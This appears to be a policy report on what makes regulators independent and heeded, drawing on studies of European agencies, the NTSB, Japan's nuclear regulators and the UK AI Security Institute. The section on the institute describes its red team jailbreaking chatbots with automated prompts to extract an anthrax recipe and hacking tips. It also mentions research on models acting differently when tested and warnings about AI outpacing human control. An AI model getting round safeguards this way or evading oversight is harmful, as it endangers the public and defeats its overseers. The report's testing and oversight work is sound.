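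Agencies with more legal independence had a larger share of appointees with ties to a governing party. The share was 14% in the fifth of appointments made to the least legally independent agencies and 35% in the fifth made to the most independent. The pattern remained after controlling for the size and age of the agency, the rule of law, the number of veto players and differences between countries. For an otherwise typical appointment, the estimated chance of a governing-party appointee was 3% at an agency with no legal independence and 26% at the agency with the most.

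His explanation is that ministers who can't give an agency orders have more reason to appoint people who will do what they want without being told. Another possible explanation is that independent agencies attract less public attention than ministries, which makes them convenient places to reward supporters. Having belonged to a party also doesn't prove that someone will follow its wishes in office, and Ennser-Jedenastik could not observe what the appointees decided.

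Ennser-Jedenastik's result and Hanretty and Koop's seem to conflict, but they fit together well if legal independence mainly protects an agency from the next government. A minister appoints a sympathetic chief for seven years, and the law then stops a later minister from another party from removing that chief. Hanretty and Koop's vulnerability figure reflects this protection, while Ennser-Jedenastik's data cover the earlier choice of whom to appoint. His earlier finding that legal independence protected chiefs with links to opposition parties is consistent with this explanation.

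This makes the rules on appointment more important for anyone drafting a law than they look in Hanretty and Koop's statistics, which leave out who appoints the head. Protection from removal does little to make an agency independent of the minister who picks its first head.

### Why the studies disagree

Maggetti asked a different question from Hanretty and Koop, so both findings can be right. Maggetti tested whether legal independence is necessary or sufficient for independence in practice, which one or two striking exceptions can rule out. Hanretty and Koop estimated its average effect, which can exist despite many exceptions. Similarly, seat belts improve the odds of surviving a car crash, even though some people survive without one and others die wearing one.

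The two studies also measured different things. Maggetti included contacts, budgets and relations with industry, while Hanretty and Koop relied on how long chiefs stayed and when they left. The two agree fairly well where they overlap, with a correlation of 0.67 between Hanretty and Koop's measure and Maggetti's figures for chiefs who left early. A law may well protect a chief's job without limiting close contacts with industry. Then the narrower measure would show an effect of the law and the broader one might not.

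The difference in sample size also matters, because an effect as modest as the one Hanretty and Koop found among 87 agencies would be very hard to detect among Maggetti's 16, especially without allowing for differences between countries. Hanretty and Koop are therefore more convincing on whether legal independence has any average effect, but the detail in Maggetti's study makes it the more convincing account of how individual agencies can be independent in practice without it.

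The two sides disagree more directly about whether agencies become more independent of politicians as they age. Gilardi and Maggetti argue that they may. Hanretty and Koop found no significant effect of age, but they also say their data can't settle the question because they have only one score for each agency's whole life. A proper test would follow the same agencies over decades.

The law governing a regulator can also change. *National de-delegation in multi-level settings* (Rangoni and Thatcher, 2022) reports that national politicians in Europe gave independent regulators significant powers over markets such as energy and communications, then set about politicising them. Many of the statutes in Hanretty and Koop's data had also changed during the 1990s. Hanretty and Koop repeated their analysis using only agency chiefs from the previous twenty years and got similar results. Still, a score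 based on the founding statute can mislead if a later government has rewritten it, and politicians are presumably most likely to rewrite the statutes of the agencies they most want to control.

### One Swiss regulator and its neighbours

Courts and other regulators, as well as ministers and companies, can constrain a regulator. *A social network-based approach to assess de facto independence of regulatory agencies* (Ingold, Varone and Stokman, 2013) includes courts and other regulators in its study of ComCom, Switzerland's telecoms regulator. The researchers sent questionnaires to 31 organisations involved in telecoms policy, and 25 replied. Each organisation named those that influenced its decisions, those whose decisions it influenced, and the three most important organisations in the field. Asking other organisations was an improvement on earlier research, which had relied partly on regulators'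 assessments of themselves.

An organisation's reputation score is the share of respondents who named it among the most important. In Ingold and colleagues' worked example, agency A has a score of 0.8, and three organisations that influence it have scores of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.2. A's share of the combined score of 2.1 is 0.38, and the remaining 0.62 is the constraint on A. The same calculation for the organisations that A influences gives A's total impact on them, which is 0.75. A's net independence is its impact minus its constraint, or 0.75 − 0.62 = 0.13.

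ComCom scored 0.54 overall. Its net independence was 0.47 from the telecoms companies, 0.10 from elected politicians and −0.03 from other regulators and the courts. The last figure is consistent with a dispute over the proposed merger of two operators, Sunrise and Orange, which ComCom favoured but the competition authority blocked.

These figures count influence over others as independence. The three groups constrained ComCom equally, at 0.28 each. ComCom appears so independent of the companies because it regulates them and therefore has a large impact on them. A regulator that fined companies heavily because a minister told it to could also score well. Like Gilardi's index, this measure mixes independence with legal powers, but it also mixes in standing.

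The constraint figures are more useful on their own. They suggest that other regulators and courts constrained ComCom as much as politicians did, which its statute doesn't show. Ingold and colleagues warn that a single case can't support general conclusions. Respondents may also misjudge influence. For example, four telecoms companies appeared to sway ComCom's decisions, but its secretary general said ComCom was responding to their market behaviour, not their opinions.

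### Autonomy through reputation

These researchers all start from the law and ask how far practice follows it. The political scientist Daniel Carpenter instead asks how some agencies with little legal protection came to act freely anyway. His book *The Forging of Bureaucratic Autonomy* (2001) covers American government departments between 1862 and 1928. According to Hanretty and Koop's summary, he attributes the independence some of them gained to the reputations they built and grounded in broad, diverse networks.

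Carpenter calls an agency autonomous when politicians defer to it even though they would have preferred it to do something else. The agency first develops an ability that nobody else in government has, and shows it in a programme that works. Farmers, doctors, businesses or reformers come to rely on the programme and say so. A politician who wants to overrule the agency must then oppose its supporters and find someone else to do the work, and often decides it isn't worth the trouble.

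An agency's supporters need to be varied, because an agency with a single powerful ally depends on that ally instead of on politicians. If its allies come from different parties, regions and professions, politicians find it harder to dismiss them as a special interest, and no single ally can dictate terms to the agency.

Carpenter's main cases are the Post Office, the Department of Agriculture and the Department of the Interior. The Post Office brought mail delivery to farms and then moved into savings accounts and parcels over the objections of bankers and private delivery companies. At the Department of Agriculture, the chief chemist, Harvey Wiley, tested food preservatives on volunteers and won the support of women's clubs, doctors and state officials for the food and drug law that Congress passed in 1906. Gifford Pinchot's foresters, in the same department, took over the national forests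 in 1905 from the Department of the Interior, which lacked their reputation and allies and won far less freedom.

All three departments worked under the same constitution and the same presidents, and their heads all served at the president's pleasure, so differences in legal protection can't explain why two did so much better than the third. Other differences might, since a department that delivers letters wins supporters more easily than one that manages land that ranchers, miners and settlers all want.

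A good reputation didn't protect officials from being dismissed or overruled, either. President Taft dismissed Pinchot in 1910 after a public quarrel with the interior secretary, though the Forest Service kept its forests. Wiley's superiors appointed a board of outside scientists, which contradicted him about a common preservative. Reputation seems to have protected the agencies' work better than the people who ran them. A rule limiting removal would protect those people more than the work.

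In Carpenter's cases, departments inside the government gained standing first, and their practical independence followed from it. People usually assume the reverse, that a body earns trust because it is independent.

The main objection is that a body whose freedom depends on its reputation has a reason to protect that reputation, even by withholding its own findings. Suppose a testing laboratory discovers signs of a fault in a popular product. Publishing would damage its reputation for accuracy if it turned out to be wrong, and might lose it allies who like the product even if it was right. Staying silent carries little risk as long as nobody else finds the fault. The laboratory could do this for years without quarrelling with a minister, and an outsider would mistake the lack of conflict for independence.

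The objection is a good one, but it applies to some agencies more than others. Staying silent about a fault is also risky, because the fault may later become public and people may learn that the laboratory knew. Concern for reputation therefore encourages candour when others can check the work, but discourages it when findings stay secret. A rule that requires publication helps in a way that a rule about dismissal doesn't, because it removes the choice to keep quiet.

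### Young bodies without powers

None of the studies of European regulators covers a body that only tests products and gives advice, so nobody can use Hanretty and Koop's estimate to calculate how much more independent a better statute would make an AI safety institute.

The rule of law had the largest effect in Hanretty and Koop's data, which may favour bodies in Britain and the United States, depending on how the effect works. Politicians in law-abiding countries may respect regulators because statutes protect them, in which case an institute without a statute gains nothing. Hanretty and Koop suggest more broadly that people used to independent courts become tolerant of other independent bodies. An institute could benefit from that tolerance without a statute, though probably less than a body that makes decisions as a court does. Their models estimate the effects of the law and of the rule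 of law separately, so the results can't distinguish between the two explanations.

The turnover of chiefs is also a poor measure of independence for a young body. An institute founded in 2023 has seen too few changes of government for a percentage to mean much. Its directors may leave because an AI company offers them several times their salary, and turnover figures would not distinguish this from political pressure. Turnover is also less relevant to a body that tests AI systems than to a regulator. Ministers may have to replace a regulator's chief to get a different ruling, but they can respond to a test result they dislike by delaying the report or asking for softer wording, without replacing the director.

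There is less research on independence from companies, although that independence may matter more for bodies that need a company's permission to see its product. *Who's behind the wheel?* examines 12 internet regulators with the fuzzy-set method Maggetti used. It argues that their freedom from corporate interests depends on formal rules combined with policy complexity, media attention and the agency's age. AI testing is complex and the institutes are young. Those two conditions probably make regulators more dependent on companies for information, and if so, testers without powers have even less to bargain with.

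Some evidence suggests that practical independence affects how much influence a regulator has on lawmaking. In a later study of financial and competition regulators in the Netherlands, Sweden and Switzerland, Maggetti found that only agencies independent of politicians in practice reached the most central position in making new laws. These agencies also enforced those laws, which gave legislators good reason to consult them early. Legislators don't have that reason to consult an AI safety institute without enforcement powers, so its influence has to come from its knowledge.

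Carpenter's departments are the closest precedent for AI safety institutes, since they too sat inside the government under heads whom the president could dismiss. But they had decades to build their reputations, and they served millions of people who saw the results directly, such as when their mail arrived. An AI safety institute does most of its work out of public view, and those best placed to judge it include the companies whose models it tests.

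## What do accident investigators and nuclear regulators show about being heeded?

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates crashes and cannot order anyone to follow its recommendations, yet most of them lead to action. Before 2011, Japan's nuclear regulator could give orders to power companies, but it belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power, and it did not make the companies prepare for a tsunami it knew was possible. The two cases suggest that independence matters most for reaching and publishing findings, and that legal powers achieve little if the body holding them doesn't want to use them.

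### Why Congress moved the crash investigators

Congress created the NTSB in 1966 and put it inside the new Department of Transportation, which handled its staffing and budget. The board was supposed to be independent in its work. But the same department contained the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which writes airline safety rules and directs air traffic, so when the board looked into a mid-air collision, its investigators might have to blame an agency in the same headquarters building.

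The Senate Committee on Commerce's *Transportation Safety Act of 1974* (1974) records that in October 1970 the two most senior officials of the FAA asked the board to let them revise its accident reports before publication. They disliked a draft that assigned the FAA some of the responsibility for a 1969 collision in which more than 80 people died. The board refused. White House aides then pressed the board's chairman to get rid of its executive director, a career civil servant and a Democrat. A former aide to a Republican senator took over most of the director's job. He had no experience in aviation safety. He told the crash investigators that the board was not independent, and he tried unsuccessfully to change its definition of "probable cause".

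In March 1973 a department official warned the chairman that Republican members might be "disciplined" if the board's annual report again discussed its place in the department. The members' accounts differ. One remembered also being told not to criticise the FAA in public, while another said the chairman had never used the word "discipline". The chairman wrote that the official later told him to ignore the threat.

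None of this shows that the department changed a finding. Two members wrote that, as far as they knew, nobody had tried to influence an accident report during their time on the board. They had some incentive to say so, but the board's refusal in 1970 supports their account. The pressure that succeeded was over jobs, which fits the earlier evidence that a body's work can withstand pressure better than the people who run it.

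The Senate Committee on Commerce nevertheless wanted the board out of the department, partly because the public would not trust an investigator that appeared to work for the agency it was investigating. The board had made the same argument in its 1971 annual report. Congress made the board a separate agency. The president nominates its five members, and the Senate confirms them for five-year terms. The law allows a president to remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, though that protection has looked weaker since President Trump began dismissing members of independent boards in 2025.

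### How a recommendation works

The NTSB's legal powers are for gathering information. Its investigators can enter an accident site, examine wreckage and inspect records without the airline's permission. An AI safety institute that can examine a model only with the developer's consent has no similar power.

NTSB investigators collect the evidence, and in major cases the board votes on the probable cause and on any recommendations. A recommendation names who should act and what they should do. The board can issue one before the final report, and can mark it as urgent if people might soon die in a similar accident. In 2025 the board issued 131 recommendations, 14 of them urgent, according to its *Annual Report to Congress 2025* (2025).

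The board then asks for a reply within 90 days, or 30 if the matter is urgent, as the NTSB's *Responding to our Safety Recommendations* explains. Staff judge whether the reply is good enough and draft an answer for the board members to approve. The recommendation stays open until the recipient has done what the board wanted or the board gives up. Closing a recommendation usually takes several years, according to the NTSB's *Safety Recommendations*, and anyone can follow its progress in an online database.

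The board can only ask a company to reply within 90 days, but *Title 49* of the U.S. Code requires the transportation secretary to do so. The secretary must tell the board in writing whether the department will adopt the whole recommendation, adopt part of it or refuse. The reply must include a timetable for whatever the department agrees to do and detailed reasons for whatever it refuses. The board must publish both the recommendation and the reply, and since 2024 it has had to do so online and free of charge. The secretary must also report to Congress every year on unfinished and refused recommendations about airlines.

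Under this duty, the secretary can refuse every recommendation but must give the reasons in writing. This prevents the department from never answering and letting the recommendation be forgotten. After another crash, reporters and victims' families can look up who refused a recommendation and why.

### What the acceptance figures count

The NTSB states that recipients have implemented 82% of the more than 13,000 recommendations it has closed. The board itself judges what counts as implemented, which includes cases where the recipient did what it asked, did more, or solved the problem in another way the board accepted. The figure excludes recommendations that are still open, even if the recipient has firmly refused them.

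In the table of 2025 figures, an "open refusal" is a recommendation that the board is still pursuing although it considers the recipient's response unacceptable.

| Recipient | Closed as acceptable | Closed as unacceptable | Acceptable share | Open refusals at year's end |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| FAA | 9 | 6 | 60% | 60 |
| Rest of the Transportation Department | 18 | 0 | 100% | 126 |
| Coast Guard | 9 | 1 | 90% | 11 |
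| Everyone else | 77 | 5 | 94% | not given |
| Total | 113 | 12 | 90% | |

The rest of the department has a perfect acceptance rate on closed recommendations but also has 126 open refusals, 62 of them from the car-safety regulator. A recipient can therefore resist a recommendation for years without lowering the acceptance rate, as long as the board keeps the recommendation open.

The department, which has to reply by law, also had a lower rate of acceptable closures than recipients that don't. Including the FAA, it had 27 out of 33, or 82%, against 93% for everyone outside it. These are small numbers from one year, and the requests differ. A railway can rewrite a training manual in a few weeks, while a regulator usually has to propose a rule, consult on it and justify its cost. Still, there is no evidence in these figures that having to reply makes a recipient more likely to agree.

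Other counts are less favorable to the board. Journalists at InvestigateTV and Indiana University's Arnolt Center examined the 1,396 recommendations that the board had sent to the FAA since 2000. According to the Arnolt Center's *Up in the Air*, nearly a quarter had been either refused or, after a later crash, replaced by a new recommendation. Unlike a refusal, a replacement may simply be a better version, but it is hardly a success if the original recommendation could have prevented the crash.

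The overall rate has barely changed. It was almost 82% when the board had issued about 12,100 recommendations, according to AVweb's *…And NTSB Struggles To Resolve Safety Issues*, and the total is now above 15,700. This stability is weaker evidence of steady influence than it looks, because the rate covers 13,000 closed cases. Even if every recipient whose case closed in 2025 had refused, the rate would have fallen by less than one percentage point.

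### Babies on laps

American rules allow a child under two to fly on an adult's lap. In 1989 a United Airlines jet crash-landed at Sioux City, Iowa, with four such children on board. The crew told the parents to put the children on the floor, and one child died. In 1990 the National Transportation Safety Board recommended that the FAA require a proper restraint for every small child.

The FAA has refused ever since, and it has a serious argument. A restraint needs its own seat, which usually means buying another ticket. Some families would drive instead, and because driving is much more dangerous than flying, the rule could lead to more child deaths than it prevented. The FAA repeated this argument when it formally decided against a requirement in 2005. The board doubted that so many families would switch to driving and asked again for a requirement in 2010. After a panel blew off an Alaska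 Airlines jet in flight in January 2024, the board listed the danger to children on laps among the safety issues it had found.

The FAA's answer may be right, so a low acceptance rate does not prove that a body is being ignored. The board asks what would have made a flight safer, while the regulator has to consider how passengers would respond. The board can fairly expect a reason that others can check, which the FAA gave here.

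The attitude of whoever runs the department matters too. The department completed more of the board's recommendations in 2010 than it had in recent years. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *U.S. Transportation Secretary Ray LaHood Announces More NTSB Recommendations Completed in 2010* (2012) linked the rise to LaHood's commitment to safety. The department had reason to credit its own secretary, but the law on replies was much the same under his predecessors, so something else must have changed.

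### A regulator that did not use its powers

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami cut the power at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan. Without cooling, three reactor cores melted, and about 150,000 people had to leave their homes. The Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) owned the plant. The plant's regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), was part of the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, which promoted nuclear power.

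Japan's parliament, the Diet, appointed a commission to investigate the Fukushima nuclear accident and gave it legal authority to obtain documents. The commission interviewed 1,167 people and concluded that the disaster was "manmade". According to *The official report of The Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission* (National Diet of Japan, 2012), the regulators and TEPCO, the plant's operator, had known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could knock out all its electricity. NISA, one of the regulators, also knew that TEPCO had taken no precautions, but did not specifically instruct it to take any. When new guidelines called for stronger protection against earthquakes, NISA left the timing to TEPCO. By the time of the accident, the company had done none of the required work on the three oldest reactors.

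NISA told the power companies that they did not need to plan for a long loss of all power, because it was unlikely and other safeguards existed. It then asked the companies to write the justification for this decision. The commission got evidence of this only by using its legal right to demand it, after NISA had failed to answer several requests.

The commission called the regulators' independence from politicians, the ministries promoting nuclear power and the companies "a mockery". It attributed this regulatory capture to a lack of expertise, because officials who knew less than the companies came to rely on them. TEPCO also had reason to resist new rules, which could interrupt its operations and strengthen lawsuits against it.

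The inquiry knew which of the many unlikely dangers facing a regulator had happened, but hindsight does not explain why NISA asked the companies to write NISA's reasons for it. A better objection is that NISA's position inside the ministry may not have been the main cause. The commission's chairman, Kiyoshi Kurokawa, put much of the blame on Japanese habits of obedience and reluctance to question authority. If he was right, moving the regulator out of the ministry would change little, and the commission itself warned that changing names and replacing people would not be enough.

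### The regulator Japan built in 2012

Japan replaced NISA with the Nuclear Regulation Authority in September 2012. It is attached to the environment ministry, which does not promote nuclear power, and the law requires its five commissioners to exercise their authority independently. The prime minister appoints them with the consent of both houses of the Diet, normally for five years, and can dismiss them early only on limited grounds such as incapacity or misconduct. The law also restricts staff from moving back to ministries that promote nuclear power, because officials who expect to return to those ministries have a reason not to annoy them.

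The authority's powers grew at the same time. Existing reactors had to meet its new safety standards before they could restart. One standard forbids important parts of a plant from standing over a fault that may have moved in the past 120,000 to 130,000 years.

That standard led to the authority's clearest refusal. In 2015 the Japan Atomic Power Company applied for a review so that it could restart the second reactor at its Tsuruga plant. In 2020 the authority discovered that the company had rewritten descriptions of rock samples in its application, and it later suspended the review. In November 2024 it rejected the application because the company could not rule out an active fault beneath the reactor. This was the first rejection under the new standards, and it came when the government wanted more nuclear power. The authority had approved 17 other reactors by then.

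Its independence is still limited, because protection from dismissal does not help much if the government can wait for a member's term to end. Kunihiko Shimazaki, the seismologist who led its early earthquake reviews, left in 2014 when his short first term ended. Power companies and some politicians had complained that he was too strict. The government's new appointees that year included a nuclear engineer who had received money from the industry.

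In 2023 the authority voted four to one to back a change that let reactors run for more than 60 years and moved control of the time limit to the economy ministry. The dissenter, Akira Ishiwatari, said the change did nothing for safety, and a commissioner who voted for it complained about a deadline set by others. The refusal at Tsuruga was therefore not typical of all the authority's decisions, though it is hard to imagine NISA making a similar refusal.

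### The five steps compared

| Step | NTSB | Japan before 2011 | Japan since 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Can enter sites and inspect records | Could inspect plants, but relied on the companies' expertise | Can withhold approval until the company supplies evidence |
| Candid finding | Separate from the agencies it may blame | Knew of the danger but let companies write the reasons for inaction | Commissioners can and do disagree openly |
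| Publication | Publishes reports, recommendations and replies | Much came out only through the Diet's inquiry | Holds its main reviews in public |
| Answer | The department must accept or give reasons | Needed no answer from anyone to act | The company must satisfy the standard |
| Action | Up to others | Could order it, but did not | The reactor stays shut without approval |

NISA failed at the second step. It had the power to force action but never settled on a finding that required any. The NTSB, by contrast, is strong at reaching findings but can only persuade others to act on them.

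The comparison can't show exactly how much independence contributed. Japan changed its regulator's structure, powers and standards together, after a disaster that made everyone more careful. There is also no acceptance rate from before the NTSB's separation to compare with later ones. The best evidence for separation is what went wrong without it, such as the FAA asking to rewrite a report about itself.

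### What happens without an accident?

The NTSB almost always investigates after a serious accident. It has wreckage, recordings and a known number of deaths, and nobody disputes that the accident occurred. AI testers often have none of this. They may report that a model could help somebody make a weapon, or that a future system might escape its operators' control, when neither has happened.

Accidents clearly make officials more likely to act on evidence of danger. In January 2025 an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington's Reagan airport, killing 67 people. Within weeks the National Transportation Safety Board found that the helicopter route passed too close to landing aircraft. It made two urgent recommendations in March, and the transportation secretary acted on them at once. Before the crash the route had stayed open, even though existing records showed that helicopters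 and airliners near the airport had come within 1,500 feet horizontally and 200 feet vertically of each other 85 times between October 2021 and December 2024.

Even an accident may not be enough to make Congress act on safety recommendations. The NTSB finished its investigation in January 2026 with 50 recommendations. One was for aircraft to carry equipment that receives the positions of others nearby. AVweb's *NTSB Presses Congress for DCA Safety Bill* mentions simulations in which this equipment could have warned pilots 59 seconds before the collision. Aero Corner's *NTSB Presses Congress to Enact All 50 DCA Collision Safety Fixes* reports that the Senate passed one bill in December 2025 and the House a different one in April 2026. Congress then left for its August recess without agreeing on a final version. In an NTSB statement, the board's chairwoman, Jennifer Homendy, complained that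 many of the serious safety gaps remained.

An AI institute should therefore expect to do worse than 82%, at least with warnings about the future. It may do better with faults it can demonstrate. If testers find a way round a model's safeguards, the developer can try the same method and see that it works, without waiting for a criminal to use it. That evidence is about as clear as a cracked part in a laboratory. A warning that the next generation of models may be uncontrollable is more like the 2006 tsunami estimate, which was plausible but expensive to act on and easy to put off.

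For warnings of that kind, Tsuruga is a more useful precedent than the NTSB. The company had to show that the fault would not move, rather than the authority having to prove that it would, and the reactor stayed shut because the company could not do so. When the NTSB's evidence leaves room for doubt, aircraft keep flying under the old rules. Where no law requires approval before release, an AI developer that doubts a tester's warning can likewise release its model while the argument continues. Copying the American duty to reply would put the developer's reasons on record, but it would not stop the release.

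## How did the British institute gain influence without legal independence?

UK AISI gained its influence by hiring people who can find faults in AI models, persuading companies to let them examine models before release, and keeping its leaders close to the prime minister. None of this rests on law, and ministers, AI companies and the American government can each take some of it away. The American government did so for 17 days in the autumn of 2026.

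### Money, staff and early access

The British government has backed the institute with £360 million (about $480 million), according to a New York Times profile in The Indian Express. UK AISI's yearly budget is about eight times CAISI's $10 million, so that sum must cover about six years.

Most of the institute's staff come from intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies. Those below the senior leaders can earn up to £145,000 a year. Many gave up multimillion-dollar pay packages at AI companies to join, and some call the job a "tour of duty", which suggests they don't expect to stay long.

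Xander Davies leads the institute's red team, which attacks AI systems to test their safeguards. In one session that the profile describes, four experts tried to get a chatbot to explain how to make anthrax. It refused when they asked directly, so they used an algorithm to send it thousands of prompts. Eventually it gave them a list of materials and a step-by-step recipe. The team also got past the safeguards on OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model in about six hours and obtained hacking tips.

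The testers send their findings to the company, which tries to fix the faults and reports back. OpenAI and Anthropic have credited the institute's work in the reports they publish with new models. This exchange helps to explain why companies cooperate even though they don't have to. Skilled attackers test their products before criminals do, and the companies can confirm a fault by repeating the attack. The institute also works with Britain's national security agencies, which know things about weapons and hackers that a company can't easily learn.

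The AI Security Institute had early access to models by December 2024, when it and its American counterpart jointly tested OpenAI's o1 before release, according to the institute's website. By the spring of 2026, the institute had found major safety gaps in every leading model it had tested, according to the profile.

Outsiders can't fully check that record because the institute shares much of its research only with certain companies and government agencies. The institute's researchers also face limits, because companies don't tell them how they train their best models. The researchers can show that a model does something dangerous, but they have less information to explain why or predict what the next model will do.

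Other governments have copied the British institute even though it lacks legal independence. Jade Leung, then its chief technology officer, visited Australia's government in 2025, and Australia opened its own AI security centre the following year.

### The Mythos test

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but kept it from the public, fearing it could find and exploit security flaws in networks around the world. UK AISI was the only government body outside the United States to receive it for safety testing. A minister later told Parliament that the institute was "one of the only labs in the world" to have worked with all the leading developers before release, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*.

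One of the institute's tests is a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network that would take a skilled human hacker about 20 hours. A long attack is harder than separate hacking puzzles because the model has to use what it finds at one step to carry out the next. That spring the institute found that models from Anthropic and OpenAI could complete the attack much faster than a person. techUK's *Government issues open letter to business leaders outlining AI cyber threats* (2026) reports the institute's conclusion that Mythos was substantially more capable of cyberattack than any model it had tested before. The institute published its findings six days after Anthropic's announcement, and security experts cited them widely.

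On 15 April, the technology secretary and the security minister warned British business leaders that new AI models could find weaknesses in software and write code to exploit them, work that had previously required rare expertise (Kendall and Jarvis, 2026, *Open letter to businesses on AI cyber threats*). The chancellor also told banks to prepare for a major security event, according to Ritchie (*Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*).

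Ministers would probably have warned businesses even without the institute's test. Anthropic had already called the model dangerous and held it back, and Richard Horne, who heads the National Cyber Security Centre, published his own warning at the same time as the ministers' letter. But calling a product dangerously powerful also advertises it, so ministers needed a second opinion from someone with nothing to sell. The institute could give one within a week because it already had the model, the test and the staff.

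The test is therefore better evidence about independence from companies than from ministers, who had no obvious reason to want a different answer. Its visible effect was also limited to advice, since an open letter advising businesses to improve their defences can't oblige an AI developer to do anything.

### The 2025 renaming

In a speech at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025, Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* said the institute would concentrate on risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". The institute would also set up a team on criminal misuse with the Home Office, the interior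 ministry.

A minister could do this with a speech because no statute defines the institute's job. But Kyle insisted that its work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said that it had focused on security from the start. If they were right, the narrowing was mostly a change in presentation. Critics explained it differently because of its timing. Britain had just declined to sign a declaration on inclusive and ethical AI at a summit in Paris, and Computing's *UK’s AI Safety Institute drops ‘safety’* described both decisions as signs that the government wanted to follow the United States towards lighter rules.

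The institute's later work mostly supports Kyle. In his *Letter AI Security Institute*, he told Parliament in 2025 that dangers might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people misusing them. The institute continued to study whether models recognise that they are being tested and change their behaviour. It also published a study that year finding that chatbots can shift people's political opinions, a subject well outside weapons and crime.

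The renaming may still have done harm. A researcher who wanted to examine whether a model treats ethnic groups differently would now struggle to get approval, and there would be no public record of projects that staff decided not to propose. Ministers exercised control by choosing the research questions, though this is milder than changing the findings.

### Close to the prime minister

Until the end of September 2026, Jade Leung held two full-time posts, as chief technology officer of the AI Security Institute and as the prime minister's adviser on AI, first under Keir Starmer and then Andy Burnham. Adam Beaumont, the institute's interim director for part of that time, had been chief AI officer at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, according to the institute's website.

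The arrangement gave the institute direct access to the prime minister, which many independent agencies lack. The person overseeing the tests already advised him, so a worrying result didn't have to pass through several layers of officials first. Links with GCHQ presumably helped too, by making it easier for the security agencies to share secrets with the institute and trust its judgement.

It also gave Leung conflicting responsibilities. When the Cabinet Office announced her move to vice-chair, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, praised her for establishing AI Growth Zones, areas where the government encourages companies to build data centres. Someone who helps attract AI investment has a reason to hope that tests of AI systems go well. Japan's pre-2011 nuclear regulator had a similar but much larger conflict. There is no evidence that Leung softened a finding. Her new posts are less demanding,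 but as security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce she still works on both policy and testing.

The institute had standing with the prime minister but was slow to respond to Parliament. In July 2026 the Commons Business and Trade Committee asked to meet its staff for an inquiry into AI and work. The committee heard nothing definite for almost two months, and the institute then offered a date when members would be away for the party conferences. Byrne (2026), in *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, complained to the institute's director, Henry de Zoete, that this was "not the way we expect public institutions to work together with Parliament". The institute may simply have had a full diary during a government reorganisation, but a body with a statutory duty to report to Parliament would have found it harder to delay the meeting.

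### The letter of November 2026

On 29 November 2026, de Zoete and his co-director, Nate Burnikell, sent Burnham a four-page letter about the risk of losing control of AI. Burnham quoted it the next day to the Liaison Committee, which consists mainly of the chairs of other Commons committees.

The letter focused on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems without human involvement. De Zoete and Burnikell pointed out that companies already use AI to help build their next models, and wrote that the prospect of doing so without people "has come a lot closer in recent months", according to The Straits Times. They also warned that clear signs of the process might appear only after it had started, according to a Politico report relayed in UA.News' *British PM to create AI committee*.

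They also warned that "current safety techniques have significant limitations" and that no reliable evidence showed those techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems. They therefore reached the conclusion Burnham quoted, that AI could outpace human control, though they said they were "highly uncertain" about it.

The institute had measurements to support part of the argument. It had found that the length of cyber tasks AI could complete alone was doubling every eight months, and that by February 2026 newer models had cut the doubling time to under five months, according to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*. Task length almost triples in a year at the slower rate, and grows more than fivefold if it doubles every five months. But this trend concerns hacking, and doesn't establish that AI can do research without people or that anyone would lose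 control of it, so the directors' uncertainty was appropriate.

Besides setting up the cabinet committee on AI, which he chairs himself, Burnham promised to use Britain's presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, to negotiate a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety in 2027. According to 10 Downing Street, it would rest on four principles:

- People can tell when AI is going wrong and can step in.
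- Developers tell governments and the public about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves the public good and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

The institute was to publish proposals for international standards before the G20 met in Miami in December 2026, and Burnham offered its expertise to other countries.

Other measures in the same announcement had different origins. The Budget had already provided another £500 million for AI testing, cyber defence and the protection of public services such as schools and hospitals. Parliament was already considering the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which covers essential services and data centres. Burnham ordered a review of cyber defences across government after the attack on the work and pensions ministry.

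The response placed no new duty on AI developers. Stuart Harvey, who runs a software company, told ITPro that the government should consider making transparency a condition of operating in Britain, because the leading AI companies were unlikely to offer it voluntarily.

### Was the letter candid or convenient?

The institute's directors stated that existing safety methods might not be enough. This was awkward for a government that wanted AI to drive economic growth, and for the companies whose cooperation the institute needs. A body anxious to please them could have written only about risks in general. The directors also avoided claiming more certainty, though doing so would have brought them more attention.

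Burnham controlled when and how the public learned of it. Andrew McDonald of Politico, quoted in The Week, thought Downing Street felt it had to "show that it has a grip on the issue". A warning from expert advisers supported Burnham's new interest in AI and gave him a reason to put AI at the centre of the G20 presidency.

Burnham wanted the finding made public, so this letter can't show how the institute would behave if its finding were unwelcome. The finding may still be true, even though it was useful to a prime minister.

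De Zoete's correspondence with Parliament in September is a slightly better test. While the government was avoiding direct answers about whether the institute had lost access to Anthropic's newest model, he confirmed in writing to a Commons committee that it had. This embarrassed ministers a little, but civil servants normally answer committees on behalf of ministers, so ministers probably knew what he would write.

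### The dispute over access in 2026

On 12 June the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, issued an order that later caused trouble for the institute. It required Anthropic to stop every foreign national from using two new models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* says the order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic couldn't easily separate its users by nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone. The Commerce Department lifted the order on 30 June, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).

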